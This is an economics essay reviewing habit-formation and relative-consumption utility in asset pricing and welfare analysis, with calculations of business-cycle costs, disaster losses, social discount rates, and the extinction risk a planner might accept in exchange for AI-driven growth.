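If risk aversion falls as people's consumption rises further above their habit, people who become richer should put a larger fraction of their savings into stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2006), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion*, tested this with about 20 years of data on American households. Among households that already owned stocks, changes in wealth had almost no effect on the fraction of liquid savings held in risky assets, and most households did not adjust their portfolios.

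Calvet and Sodini, in *Twin Picks*, reach the opposite conclusion from data on Swedish twins. They find that the share invested in risky assets rises with financial wealth, and they regard their results as strong support for habit formation.

*Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (Meeuwis, 2020) helps explain why the evidence is mixed. A rise in financial wealth changes the share of a person's total wealth that consists of future earnings, which affects the best portfolio even if risk aversion is constant. Meeuwis separated this effect from changes in risk aversion using records of millions of American retirement investors, and found that a permanent 10% rise in income reduced risk aversion by only 1.7%.

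In Campbell and Cochrane's model, a person whose own consumption rose by 10% while habit stayed fixed would see S rise from 0.057 to 0.143 and R fall from 35 to 14, a drop of 60%. Part of the gap between 60% and 1.7% could close if people who earn more start comparing themselves with richer people. Campbell and Cochrane need separate reference groups anyway, because with a single habit for everyone, people who consumed 6% less than average would be below it. But the gap is too large to attribute to reference groups without evidence that they change so quickly.

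The model might describe the whole economy well even if no household has such a habit. Campbell and Cochrane cite Constantinides and Duffie, who showed that people with ordinary utility and low risk aversion could produce the same share prices if their individual incomes became more uncertain in recessions.

### How long habits last

Lynch and Randall (2011), in *Why Surplus Consumption in the Habit Model May be Less Persistent*, criticize the persistence Campbell and Cochrane chose for S. They point out that it makes the last two years of consumption account for less than 26% of habit, and the last four years for less than half. Ravina's credit-card study, which found that last quarter's spending had a large effect, suggests that habits form much faster.

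High persistence also makes the model wrong about which shares earn most. Value shares, which are cheap relative to the company's assets, have earned more than growth shares, whose payoffs lie further in the future. If S takes years to recover, a recession lowers the price of distant payoffs most, so growth shares should earn more to compensate investors. Lynch and Randall (2023), in *Fast-Moving Habit*, find that a habit that adjusts quickly can produce the higher return on value shares. But to keep long-run returns predictable, they have to assume that the mean and volatility of consumption growth also change slowly over time.

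A recent estimate is consistent with this. *The Role of Composite Habits in Asset Prices and Business Cycles* (Dmitriev and He, 2025) uses American data on output, consumption, investment and working hours, and finds very strong habits with only moderate persistence. Its habit covers leisure as well as consumption, so the figures are not directly comparable with Campbell and Cochrane's.

### A temporary fall and permanent growth

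An R of 35 measures how the value of an extra dollar responds to a change in consumption before habit adjusts, while a γ of 2 measures the response after habit has changed by the same proportion. If everyone's consumption falls by 1% and habit has not yet adjusted, the surplus falls from 5.7% of the original consumption to 4.7%, and an extra dollar becomes worth 47% more. If consumption stays 1% lower permanently and habit also falls by 1%, the surplus is only 1% smaller and an extra dollar is worth 2% more.

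The same contrast appears in people's willingness to gamble. With habit fixed at its present level, a person would accept a 50% chance of losing at most 2.8% of their own consumption for a 50% chance of doubling it. If everyone's consumption doubled or fell together and habit fully adjusted to the outcome, they would risk losing up to a third, as under ordinary utility with a curvature of 2.

The high aversion to temporary falls makes recessions costly. Campbell and Cochrane (1995) noted in *By Force of Habit*, an earlier version of their paper, that fluctuations have important welfare costs in the model. But for a planner who compares growth paths along which S stays the same, curvature is γ, or 2, as it is in the difference form with a constant a. Using 35 instead in Jones's formula for infinite consumption, with v at 6, would wrongly give a cutoff of 0.014% rather than 7.1%.

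### The extinction risk worth accepting when S is constant

The cutoffs below are new calculations, since Campbell and Cochrane do not discuss extinction. The calculations use Jones's net discount rate of 2% and ordinary growth of 2%, and again assume that habit does not affect ū.

When S again replaces 1−a, the planner's v is the individual's v divided by S. If the observed value of 6 is an individual's v, the planner's v is 6/0.057, or about 105.

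| What the observed 6 measures | Planner's v | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's v | 6 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Individual v | 105 | 0.31% | 0.47% |

The first row matches Jones's result without habits. The second applies only if households subtract a habit equal to 94% of consumption. If Constantinides and Duffie's explanation is right, there is no such habit, and dividing by S would be a mistake. Campbell and Cochrane admit that their habit may seem extreme and say that a less ambitious calibration would allow a larger surplus. With an external habit of 0.71, the average estimate from national consumption data, the planner's v would be about 21 and the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 2.3%.

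The individual's v would also be very unstable. At γ = 2, v is roughly proportional to S², so a recession that halved S would cut v from 6 to about 1.5, and at the upper limit of S, v would be about 16. If the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs does not vary this much over the business cycle, that would be evidence against using the second row.

S would change in an AI boom. If growth rose to 10% while the rule for S still treated about 2% as normal, each year's growth would count as a large positive shock, and S would approach its upper limit of 0.094 within a year. If S stayed there, the cutoffs for 10% growth would rise to at most 5.8% and 0.38%. The cutoffs for infinite consumption would not change, because utility reaches its ceiling anyway.

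The end of a boom could matter more. If people had come to treat 10% growth as normal and growth then fell back to 2%, the rule would push S almost to zero, even though consumption was still rising. Campbell and Cochrane fitted the rule to ordinary growth with small fluctuations, so it is a poor guide to such a large drop.

The value of γ is also less certain than the calibration suggests. Campbell and Cochrane report that a γ of about 0.7 fits American share data going back to 1871, which have a lower Sharpe ratio than the postwar data. Fitting the postwar data requires a γ of about 4 if the model's shares pay realistic dividends. With γ at 0.7, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, even for 10% growth. With γ at 4 and the planner's v at 6, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1.3%, even for infinite consumption.

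The dispute over persistence also affects γ. In normal times the highest Sharpe ratio in the model is √(γ(1−φ)), so share prices determine only the product of γ and 1−φ. If S recovered twice as fast, closing half the gap in two and a half years, γ would have to be about 1 to give the same Sharpe ratio. S̄ would fall to about 0.029, and R would still be 35. The planner would then have log utility and would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. The cutoff for 10% growth would be 36% if the observed value of 6 is the planner's v, and 1.9% if it is an individual's.

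## Consumption disasters and sudden jumps

An AI catastrophe might not kill everyone. It could destroy much of the economy, or kill some people and leave the survivors about as rich as before. Habit formation makes a sudden fall in consumption much more painful, but does not change what people lose by dying.

### Lost consumption and lost lives

Most economic studies of catastrophes consider only lost consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove the threat. They use CRRA utility, without habit formation or comparisons with other people's consumption.

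In one example, γ is 2 and two events would each halve consumption at a future date. Society would give up 33% of consumption to prevent one of them if it were the only threat, and 40% if the other remained. The figure is higher in the second case because people who expect to be poorer value each remaining dollar more. But society would give up only 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because a second sacrifice of 40% would hurt more than the first.

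Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven real threats. Society would give up 16% of consumption to remove the threat of a mega-virus at γ = 2, and 31% at γ = 4. For a climate catastrophe, which they treat as unlikely but severe, the figure is 5% at γ = 2 and 18% at γ = 4. Preventing all seven threats is worth 34% of consumption at γ = 2, less than the 46% total of the separate figures. At the same γ, society should prevent only five of them, even though each passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

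A later paper, Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), also uses CRRA utility but treats deaths separately. It sets the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption. At γ = 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption. An event that killed 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the Spanish flu, would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. The table gives the main estimates, which use γ = 3.

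| Threat | Average frequency | Average loss | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, lower risk | Every 50 years | 4% of people | 10% of consumption |
| Pandemics, higher risk | Every 25 years | 4% of people | 18% |
| Consumption disasters, lower risk | Every 13 years | 12% of consumption | 23% |
| Consumption disasters, higher risk | Every 3.4 years | 5% of consumption | 31% |

The pandemic figures would be about a third lower without the threat of consumption disasters. They also depend on the value assigned to a life. Martin and Pindyck warn that individual values of life, multiplied by the US population, total about $3,000 trillion, about four times the present value of the next 40 years of GDP. But even if a life is worth only two or three times lifetime consumption, society would give up 4–9% of consumption to prevent pandemics.

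### When consumption falls to the level of habit

Suppose now that people subtract a habit from their consumption, with a surplus ratio S of 0.3 and γ of 2. Someone who consumes 100 has a habit of 70 and a surplus of 30. If consumption suddenly falls by 20%, the surplus falls by two thirds, to 10. A 30% fall removes all of it. Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches habit, and below habit the formula gives no usable answer.

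The next table shows the welfare loss from a one-year fall in consumption for a person whose habit stays fixed. The losses are new calculations, measured in years of consumption and valued at the person's marginal utility before the fall. The ratio and difference forms have the same individual risk aversion, 2/0.3 or about 6.7.

| Fall in consumption | No habit, γ = 2 | Ratio form, R = 6.7 | Difference form, S = 0.3 |
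|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 29% | 0.41 | 1.05 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.16 | Unlimited |

The ratio and difference forms of habit give nearly the same result for a 10% fall in consumption, but in the difference form no amount of later consumption could make up for a 30% fall. The ratio form avoids this because it divides consumption by habit instead of subtracting habit from it, so utility stays defined at any positive level of consumption, even one below habit.

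A lagging habit avoids the problem in the difference form only if consumption falls gradually. Suppose people subtract 70% of a habit that adjusts at θ = 0.2, and consumption has been steady. After a 30% fall, their surplus is 2% of their original consumption if the fall took one year and 8% if it took five. With a slower habit, at θ = 0.05, the five-year fall leaves a surplus of only about 2.6%. A slower habit helps only after fast growth, when it leaves people further above their habit. After a long period of 10% growth, S would be 77% at θ = 0.05 and 53% at θ = 0.2.

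A person can also prepare by saving. *Optimal Investment and Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint* (2021) models people who must always consume at least a given share of their habit. Before they choose to consume more than this minimum, they need wealth of about 50 times their habit if the share is 100%, but only about three times if it is 75%. However, savings are little help in a disaster that destroys everyone's wealth at once.

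Campbell and Cochrane's nonlinear rule avoids the problem by making habit fall as soon as consumption does. The rule determines the logarithm of S, so S can become very small but never reaches zero. In the monthly version, a sudden 10% fall in consumption lowers habit by about 5.5% and reduces S from its normal 5.7% to 1%.

### Share prices when disasters and habit interact

Some economists explain the high average return on shares by investors' fear of a rare collapse in consumption. With ordinary utility, this explanation usually requires a collapse of 40–60% every few decades. Du's *General equilibrium pricing of options with habit formation and event risks* (2011) combines such collapses with an external habit. The habit's effect on risk aversion makes share prices fall by more than dividends do.

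An earlier version, *How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?* (2008), explains the design and estimates the size of the disasters. Consumption usually grows, with small shocks, but occasionally drops instantly. A nonlinear rule for habit keeps the surplus above zero however large the drop.

The estimates come mainly from put options, which investors buy as insurance against a crash. Traders compare option prices using a measure called implied volatility, which is 10.4 percentage points higher for options that pay only after a large fall in share prices than for ordinary ones. A model by the economist Robert Barro, with a 37% fall in consumption every 60 years and no habit, implies a gap of more than 18 points. A habit model without disasters implies a gap of only about 3. A model with both habit and disasters fits the prices if consumption falls by 13.5–17.6% every 36–64 years,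 which would cut share prices by 36–56%.

These disasters are larger than the worst yearly fall in US consumption in the past century, which was 9.9%, and real crises unfold over years instead of in an instant. The smaller estimates still show how hard it is to infer the size of a feared disaster from the return on shares, because investors may expect either a huge collapse or a smaller one that habit makes more painful.

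The habit model in Bekaert and Engstrom's *Asset Return Dynamics Under Habits and Bad Environment Good Environment* reaches a similar fit without adding disasters as separate events. It lets the odds of very bad consumption growth vary over time, and it matches both average share returns and option prices.

### A month of fasting

Campbell and Cochrane designed their habit rule so that more consumption would always be better for society. Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009), in *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, show that in the monthly version this is true only of very small changes. Destroying less than 0.07% of one month's output makes people worse off, but destroying somewhat more makes them better off because their habit falls.

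If the government made everyone consume 10% less for one month each year, people would gain as much as they would from a permanent rise of nearly 16% in consumption. A 5% cut would be worth a permanent rise of about 9%, but a 20% cut would leave people worse off.

The gain comes from the sensitivity λ, which is higher when S is low. In normal times λ is 16.5, so a 10% cut in consumption lowers S from 5.7% to 1%, which raises λ to 36. When consumption recovers the next month, S therefore rises by far more than it fell, to about 46%. Habit falls from 94% of consumption before the cut to 54% after the recovery, and takes years to build up again.

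Most of the fall in habit happens while consumption is rising, which is the opposite of what Campbell and Cochrane intended. Habit can also move the wrong way without deliberate cuts in consumption. In Ljungqvist and Uhlig's simulations without any intervention, about a quarter of the months with above-average growth left habit lower than average growth would have.

People could exploit the same effect by saving. If they could store about 10% of output and consume it in a binge every other month, the gain would be worth as much as a permanent rise in consumption of more than 30%. By contrast, with an ordinary habit that responds linearly to past consumption, destroying output in a steadily growing economy always makes people worse off.

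### Daily steps and true jumps

Campbell and Cochrane (2015), in *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*, confirm the monthly result but show that it disappears in a daily version. They lower consumption a little each day for a month, restore it in the same way, and recalculate λ every day. λ rises as S falls and comes back down through the same values as S recovers. If the episode is fast enough, S ends where it started, so the lost consumption doesn't lower people's habit.

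Ljungqvist and Uhlig themselves noted that the effect might vanish in continuous time. They could still suppose that the government destroys output for only a day. The effect would then return in a model with daily steps and vanish again in one with hourly steps. The underlying question is what happens when consumption jumps.

The original model covers only continuous changes in consumption, and Campbell and Cochrane describe two ways to extend it to jumps. One applies the value of λ from just before the jump to the entire jump, which makes destroying output beneficial. The other treats a jump as a very fast continuous change, which removes the benefit. Both extensions agree with the original model when consumption does not jump.

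They compare the choice to modelling a crash in share prices. If prices fall faster than investors can trade, investors may go bankrupt, and a model of that danger should use the first method. For habit, they prefer the second method, because the first would imply that a government could make everyone better off by cutting the power for a millisecond. This choice is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which results make sense.

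Campbell and Cochrane also point out that adding any function of average consumption to utility would not change share prices, because individuals take the average as given and the extra term does not affect what they buy. But the term could reverse the conclusion about destroying output. The model can therefore still explain share prices even if that conclusion is wrong, but it is a weaker guide for planners, who need to know how people benefit when everyone's consumption changes.

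### A sudden AI boom or collapse

Growth of 10% a year raises consumption by only about 0.8% a month, so the two ways of treating jumps give similar results. Their results differ greatly when consumption changes suddenly. The table shows new calculations of the surplus just after a jump, as a multiple of the normal surplus.

| Treatment of habit | Consumption doubles | Consumption falls by 10% | Consumption falls by 20% |
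|---|---|---|---|
| Habit stays fixed | 19 | Below zero | Below zero |
| Nonlinear rule, λ fixed during the jump | 190,000 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Nonlinear rule, λ adjusts during the jump | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| Habit adjusts fully | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With λ fixed, a sudden doubling of consumption makes habit negative, which has no sensible meaning. Letting λ adjust gives a plausible answer for the boom but makes the answer for the collapse much worse. If the planner's v is 6, a single month with consumption 20% lower is as bad as losing eight months of life when λ is fixed, and about a thousand years when it adjusts. Neither figure is a sound basis for policy, and Campbell and Cochrane warn in their reply against applying simplified models far outside the range they were built for.

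The simpler difference form has trouble with a boom that ends. Suppose again that people have S = 0.3, and that AI raises their consumption by 43% and habit catches up. If consumption then returns to today's level, it falls by 30%, which eliminates their whole surplus. Their utility falls without limit, even though they consume as much as they do now. In the ratio form with R = 6.7, a year at the old level is a loss equivalent to 1.16 years of the higher consumption, which is severe but finite.

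The ratio form can also limit the value of a boom. In *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation preferences* (2024), utility depends only on consumption relative to habit. Consuming more now raises the habit level against which people judge later consumption, so total utility stays finite however little they discount the future.

### Why fear of disasters is different from fear of extinction

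Higher curvature (γ) makes a large fall in consumption worse, but it does not make death worse if the value of life is estimated from what people pay for safety. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the death of 30% of the population is about five times as bad as a permanent 30% fall in everyone's consumption at γ = 2. At γ = 10, the fall in consumption is worse than the deaths.

Habit has a similar effect. With γ = 2 and S = 0.3, a one-year fall of 20% causes a welfare loss worth 0.60 years of consumption, compared with 0.25 without habit. The individual's v is 6 in both cases, because it comes from the same wage data. With Jones's discount rate and ordinary growth, a planner would accept an extinction risk of about 0.2% to prevent one certain disaster of this kind, compared with 0.08% without habit. So if AI could prevent wars, pandemics or financial crises, a stronger fear of consumption disasters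 would be a reason to accept more extinction risk.

When AI offers faster growth instead, the extinction-risk cutoff depends on the curvature of utility after habit has adjusted. With γ = 1 and S = 0.3, individual risk aversion is 3.3, yet the cutoff for 10% growth is 16% if the observed v of 6 is an individual's and 36% if it is the planner's. Both are well above Jones's 4.9% for people with a risk aversion of 2 and no habit.

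Under the difference form, a year of disaster can be worse than a year of being dead. If the individual's v is 6, the utility lost in a year of being dead is worth six years of consumption, while the utility lost in a year when consumption falls by 29% and habit stays fixed is worth 8.7. Without habit, consumption would have to fall by about 86% to make the year as bad as being dead. But survivors can get used to being poorer. Once habit has adjusted to a permanent 30% fall in consumption, each year of life has only about 2% less utility than before the collapse, while extinction removes all the utility of every later year.

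## The welfare cost of economic fluctuations

Ordinary recessions reduce consumption far less than a disaster would, but they happen every few years. In his 1987 book *Models of Business Cycles*, the economist Robert Lucas calculated that people would permanently give up less than a hundredth of one per cent of their consumption to eliminate these swings. Economists who added habits to the calculation have reached very different estimates, depending on whether they set the preferences in their models to explain share prices or to explain how much people consume, work and invest.

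### Lucas's calculation

Lucas compares two paths of consumption with the same average. One grows smoothly along a trend. The other moves randomly above and below it, and the logarithm of the deviation has a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With CRRA utility, the swings multiply the average of c^(1−γ) by e^(−γ(1−γ)s²/2). If w is the proportional rise in consumption that would make up for them, then

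(1 + w)^(1−γ) × e^(−γ(1−γ)s²/2) = 1.

Taking logarithms and dividing by 1−γ gives log(1 + w) = γs²/2, or approximately

w = γs²/2.

The cost is half of risk aversion times the variance of consumption around its trend. The same formula holds for log utility.

The result depends on how closely the trend follows the data. *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization* (Barlevy, 2005) reports that Lucas's original s was 1.3%, which gives a cost of 0.008% at γ = 1. *Macroeconomic Priorities*, Lucas's 2003 lecture, repeats the calculation with American data for 1947–2001. A flexible trend leaves an s of 2.2%, and a straight line leaves 3.2%. With log utility (γ = 1), these imply costs of 0.02% and 0.05%. The larger cost is only about $31 a year for someone who consumes $61,000. At γ = 4, the larger cost rises to 0.2% of consumption.

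Growth is worth far more in the same framework. *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth* (Barlevy, 2003) reports that people with log utility would give up as much as 20% of their consumption for one extra percentage point of yearly growth. Lucas discounted utility by 5% a year, so if years are weighted by how much they matter to the planner, the average year is 19 years ahead. By then, the extra growth has made people about 20% richer.

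This comparison somewhat overstates the value of growth. Cohen (2000) points out in *A Quantitative Defense of Stabilization Policy* that Lucas used log utility to value growth even when he let risk aversion exceed 1 to value fluctuations. Allowing for higher curvature in both calculations cuts the value of growth to about a quarter, because richer people gain less from additional consumption. Cohen also suggests that stabilisation could mean filling in recessions without flattening booms. This would raise average consumption, and at a risk aversion of 5 it would be worth 1% of consumption instead of 0.04%.

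### How habit raises the cost

Most recessions end before people get used to consuming less. If habit stays fixed, Ljungqvist and Uhlig's formula for the difference form applies, with the surplus ratio S in place of 1−a. To steady their own consumption, one person would give up about

γs²/(2S).

If everyone gave up the same share of consumption for ever, habit would eventually fall too. The sacrifice would then hurt less, so people would accept a larger one, about

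γs²/(2S²).

Campbell and Cochrane put the normal surplus at 5.7% of consumption and γ at 2. With Lucas's original s of 1.3%, the cost is 0.017% without habit, 0.3% for one person with a fixed habit, and about 5% when everyone makes the sacrifice. These new calculations are valid only for small swings in consumption. With an s of 3.2%, a fall of less than two standard deviations would eliminate the surplus.

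Campbell and Cochrane's full model also implies important welfare costs, as they noted in their 1995 working paper, because it reproduces the high average return on American shares. If investors dislike unstable consumption so much that they demand a large reward for owning shares that lose value in recessions, they should also be willing to pay a lot for stability.

### Preferences that fit the business cycle

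*On measuring the welfare cost of business cycles* (Otrok, 2001) sets preferences differently and finds a tiny cost. It uses a real business cycle model, in which shocks such as changes in productivity cause booms and recessions, and a typical household responds by changing how much it works, consumes and invests. The household's utility can depend on past consumption through habit or because past purchases continue to provide benefits. Otrok uses Bayesian methods to estimate these preferences together with the rest of the model, so that the model reproduces observed fluctuations.

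Otrok's estimated preferences differ greatly from those other researchers had assumed, and the resulting cost is 0.004% of consumption, half of Lucas's original figure. A household with a very strong habit would use its savings and working hours to keep consumption steady. Campbell and Cochrane acknowledge that in many habit models people smooth away most consumption fluctuations once they can choose how much to produce. Because actual consumption fluctuates, Otrok's method tends to yield preferences under which fluctuations do little harm.

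But a strong aversion to risk need not affect output or working hours. Lopez (2023), in *Welfare Implications of Asset Pricing Facts*, puts Campbell and Cochrane's consumption habit into a model where prices adjust slowly. People in the model also form habits over what they produce at home, which cancels the consumption habit's unrealistic effect on working hours. Output and inflation then behave almost exactly as they do without habit, but the welfare results are very different. If the central bank minimised swings in consumption instead of targeting inflation, people would gain as much as from a 25% increase in consumption.

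Thomas Tallarini found a similar separation using preferences with separate parameters for risk aversion and willingness to move consumption between years. A risk aversion of about 100 explains the return on shares while hardly changing output or investment. It also implies that people would give up about 10% of consumption to remove all risk. A model's good fit to the business cycle is therefore weak evidence that fluctuations reduce welfare only slightly.

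The case for a large cost also lacks evidence from outside the stock market. Lucas argues that if people were that averse to risk, their aversion should appear in other choices. Nobody has found a risk aversion of 50 or 100 in the insurance people buy, in how they spread their investments or in the extra pay they demand for jobs with uncertain earnings. The same objection applies to Campbell and Cochrane's habit model.

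### Temporary swings and permanent shocks

Lucas assumes that a bad year says nothing about the next one. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, a fall in consumption lowers the whole expected future path, so uncertainty accumulates. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of s, the variance of log consumption t years ahead is ts². With log utility and a discount rate of r, removing all this uncertainty is worth

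s²/(2r)

of consumption. At Campbell and Cochrane's s of 1.5% and Jones's r of 2%, this is 0.56%, even without habit. Temporary swings of the same size would cost only 0.011%.

*Using Asset Prices to Measure the Cost of Business Cycles* (Alvarez and Jermann, 2000) separates the two kinds of risk without choosing a utility function. It compares the value of an asset that pays whatever people consume with that of one that pays a steadier amount. Claims to consumption are not traded, so the paper infers these values from American share and bond prices.

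| Risk removed | Cost as a share of consumption | Equivalent extra yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles of up to eight years, 1954–97 | 0.30% | Less than 0.01 percentage points |
| Cycles of up to eight years, 1889–1997 | 0.55% | Less than 0.01 percentage points |
| All uncertainty about consumption | Around 30% in many cases | About 1 percentage point |

The published version, *Using Asset Prices to Measure the Cost of Business Cycles* (2004), puts the cost of short cycles at 0.08–0.49%. Investors seem to fear mostly slow growth over long periods, which ordinary policies against recessions could do little to prevent. These estimates are upper limits, because they are based on the value of the first small reduction in risk, and later reductions are worth less.

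We can infer from market prices how much a person would give up to steady their own consumption. Alvarez and Jermann show that if people compare their consumption with others' in the ways economists use to explain share prices, steadying everyone's consumption is worth no more to that person than steadying only their own, and usually less. Their measure compensates one person while everyone else's consumption stays the same. If everyone gave up consumption, the level people compare themselves with would fall too, and each person would be willing to give up more, as in the formula with S².

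Melino (2006), in *Measuring the Cost of Economic Fluctuations*, also finds that preferences fitted to share and bond returns raise Lucas's estimate about a hundredfold, mostly because of long-run risk. His strongest criticism of Lucas is that including the Great Depression in the data raises the cost at γ = 4 only to 0.34%, which would mean that preventing the Depression was hardly worthwhile. This is a good reason to distrust the standard calculation for large shocks, though it does not show that habit formation is the right replacement.

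Lopez's more recent evidence suggests that short-run risk matters more. Prices of bonds and stock-index options from 1994 to 2018 imply that people would give up half a percentage point of next year's growth to remove uncertainty about that year's consumption. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, the figure rose to between two and three points. This does not directly conflict with Alvarez and Jermann's estimate for short cycles, because theirs leaves out lasting changes and Lopez's covers all the risk in next year's consumption. A lagging habit could explain why people seem willing to give up so much to avoid short-run risk, since they have had no time to adapt.

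### What averages leave out

A small fall in average consumption can mean large losses for a few people. Lucas reviews results by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who put the gain from removing business cycles at about 0.1% of consumption on average, but at 4% for unemployed people with little wealth. This difference comes from the difficulty of borrowing or insuring against a lost job, not from habit formation.

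Surveys also suggest that people value stability more than Lucas's formula implies. Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation*, asked consumers what they would pay for stability. UT Austin's *What Would You Pay to Eliminate Business Cycles or Inflation* (2025) reports that these consumers would give up a significant part of their potential income. But people who would pay more to end business cycles would also pay more to reduce inflation. Their answers may therefore reflect a general wish for economic security, and researchers cannot use them to identify habit formation.

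### A steady boom and a volatile one

Suppose people consume 100 a year today and AI raises the average to 150. In a steady boom, they consume 150 every year. In a volatile boom, their consumption alternates between 165 and 135. The average is the same, and even in the bad years they consume more than they do today.

With ordinary utility and γ = 2, the volatile boom is as good as a steady 148.5, so the swings cost only 1% of consumption. The cost is larger if people have a habit equal to 70% of average consumption that adjusts too slowly to follow the yearly swings. Once the boom has lasted long enough for habit to reach 105, their surplus over habit alternates between 60 and 30, which at γ = 2 is as good as a constant surplus of 40. A steady consumption of 133 would give the same surplus once people were used to it, so the swings cost 11% of consumption, a third of the gain from the boom.

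The table shows the steady level of consumption that would be as good as each boom. Both forms use an individual risk aversion of 6.7, and the ratio form uses a = 0.7.

| Yearly swings around 150 | No habit, γ = 2 | Difference form, γ = 2 | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 10% up or down | 148.5 | 133 | 135 |
| 20% up or down | 144 | 83 | 101 |

With swings of 20%, people in the difference form would be better off with today's steady 100 than with the boom, even though their consumption in the boom would never fall below 120. Habit makes stability more valuable relative to the level of consumption because sudden falls hurt more and a permanently higher level brings less lasting benefit. This result requires a reference level that adjusts with a lag. If people compared themselves only with others' current consumption, a boom with swings of 10% would be worth a steady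 148.5 in the difference form, the same as with ordinary utility.

Volatility also lowers the extinction risk worth accepting. Suppose consumption would stay at 100 without AI, the planner's v is 6 and γ is 2. If we ignore the years before habit catches up, the planner would accept a one-time risk of 5.3% for the steady boom, with or without habit. Swings of 10% lower this to 5.2% without habit and 4.0% with habit in the difference form. With swings of 20%, the planner would accept no risk under the difference form.

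Swings matter much less if growth continues. In Jones's model with permanent 10% growth, using the difference form with a surplus of 30%, swings of 10% around the trend would lower the cutoff only from 4.9% to 4.6%. People soon become so rich that even a bad year leaves their utility close to its ceiling.

These examples take the swings in consumption as given. In practice, people would try to save in good years for bad ones, and those with stronger habits would try harder. Volatile output during a boom would then cause smaller swings in consumption, unless saving became difficult or the bad years destroyed their savings.

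Volatility might also make the boom smaller. Barlevy argues that each extra dollar of investment adds less to growth when investment is already high, so an economy that alternates between high and low investment grows more slowly than one that steadily invests the same average amount. He estimates that removing fluctuations would raise American growth from 2.0% to 2.4–2.5% a year, a gain worth 8–10% of consumption with log utility and no habit. Lucas calls this research promising but objects that the estimate depends on how quickly the returns to investment diminish, and there is little evidence on that.

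## The social discount rate

Governments often use a social discount rate to weigh costs today against benefits that arrive decades later. It is the yearly rate at which an extra dollar of consumption loses value the later people receive it. In an example from Heal's *Discounting* (2007), $100 a century from now is worth $5 today at a rate of 3% a year. The rate depends on how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer, so comparison with others and habit formation affect it.

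### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a project gives one extra dollar to someone alive t years from now. The dollar adds u'(c) to that person's utility, and the planner discounts this by e^(−ρt). With CRRA utility and no comparisons, the dollar is worth

e^(−ρt) × c^(−γ).

The first factor shrinks at the rate ρ. If consumption grows at the rate g, the second shrinks at the rate γg. The discount rate is the sum of the two:

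ρ + γg.

This is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and g = 2%, the rate is 5%. Four of the five percentage points come from the assumption that people in the future will be richer and need the dollar less. If they were going to be poorer, g would be negative and the discount rate could be negative too.

Traeger notes that, strictly speaking, Ramsey's equation equates this sum with the interest rate in equilibrium. The sum describes how a planner values consumption, whatever the market interest rate is.

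Economists disagree about ρ because it is partly an ethical choice. Ramsey thought it indefensible to give later people's enjoyment less weight. Drupp et al. (2015) asked 197 experts what long-term social discount rate they would recommend. The median answer was 2%, and 92% were comfortable with a rate between 1% and 3%, but only a minority recommended the rate the Ramsey rule implied.

### Three discount rates

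Johansson-Stenman and Sterner added relative consumption to this theory. They consider a small project that reduces consumption today and raises it by more later, and they compare three rates at which someone might discount the later gain.

- The conventional Ramsey rate is ρ + Rg. It uses individual risk aversion, as if each person were the only one getting richer.
- The private rate is the one an individual would use, knowing that everyone else will be richer too.
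- The social rate is the planner's. It also allows for the harm that each person's consumption does to others.

The private rate differs from the Ramsey rate because of what richer neighbours do to the value of a person's own dollar. In the general utility function that contains both the ratio and the difference form, a 1% rise in everyone else's consumption raises a person's marginal utility by a(R−σ)%, where σ is 1 in the ratio form and 0 in the difference form. Marginal utility therefore falls more slowly than it would if the person got rich alone, and the private rate is

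ρ + [R − a(R−σ)]g = ρ + [(1−a)R + aσ]g.

The square brackets on the right contain the planner's curvature, γ. When a is constant, the planner's marginal utility falls as fast as the individual's, so the social rate equals the private rate.

### When positionality rises with consumption

The first of their two main results is that the social rate exceeds the private rate if a rises as people get richer. More of each future dollar's benefit then disappears when others gain too, so future consumption is worth less to the planner than to an individual. Over t years, the gap between the two rates is

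(1/t) × log[(1 − a today) / (1 − a in t years)].

If a rises from 0.4 to 0.5 over 50 years, the social rate is about 0.36 percentage points higher than the private one. If a falls as people get richer, the social rate is lower than the private one. The study of 109 countries makes such a fall harder to rule out.

Turri's utility function, in which absolute consumption cannot fully replace relative consumption, gives a larger gap between the individual's and the planner's discount rates. With log utility, a = 0.5 today, η = 0.5, ρ = 1% and 2% growth, individuals discount at 3%. The planner discounts at 4% today and at close to 5% once people are much richer.

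### When the social rate is below the Ramsey rate

The other main result concerns the Ramsey rate, which matters more for climate policy because governments often use it. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that the difference between individual risk aversion and the planner's curvature has two parts:

R − γ = σ + h.

Here h measures a person's aversion to risk in other people's consumption. It is positive if the person prefers others' average consumption to be certain rather than uncertain with the same mean. The term σ measures how the compensation a person needs changes as others get richer. It is positive if each extra dollar others gain requires less compensation than the last, and zero if each requires the same amount. When σ + h is positive, γ is below R and the social rate is below the Ramsey rate.

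In the difference form, for example, a person's surplus rises by a larger percentage when they alone get richer than when everyone does. A planner who applies individual risk aversion to shared growth therefore overestimates how fast the value of an extra dollar falls.

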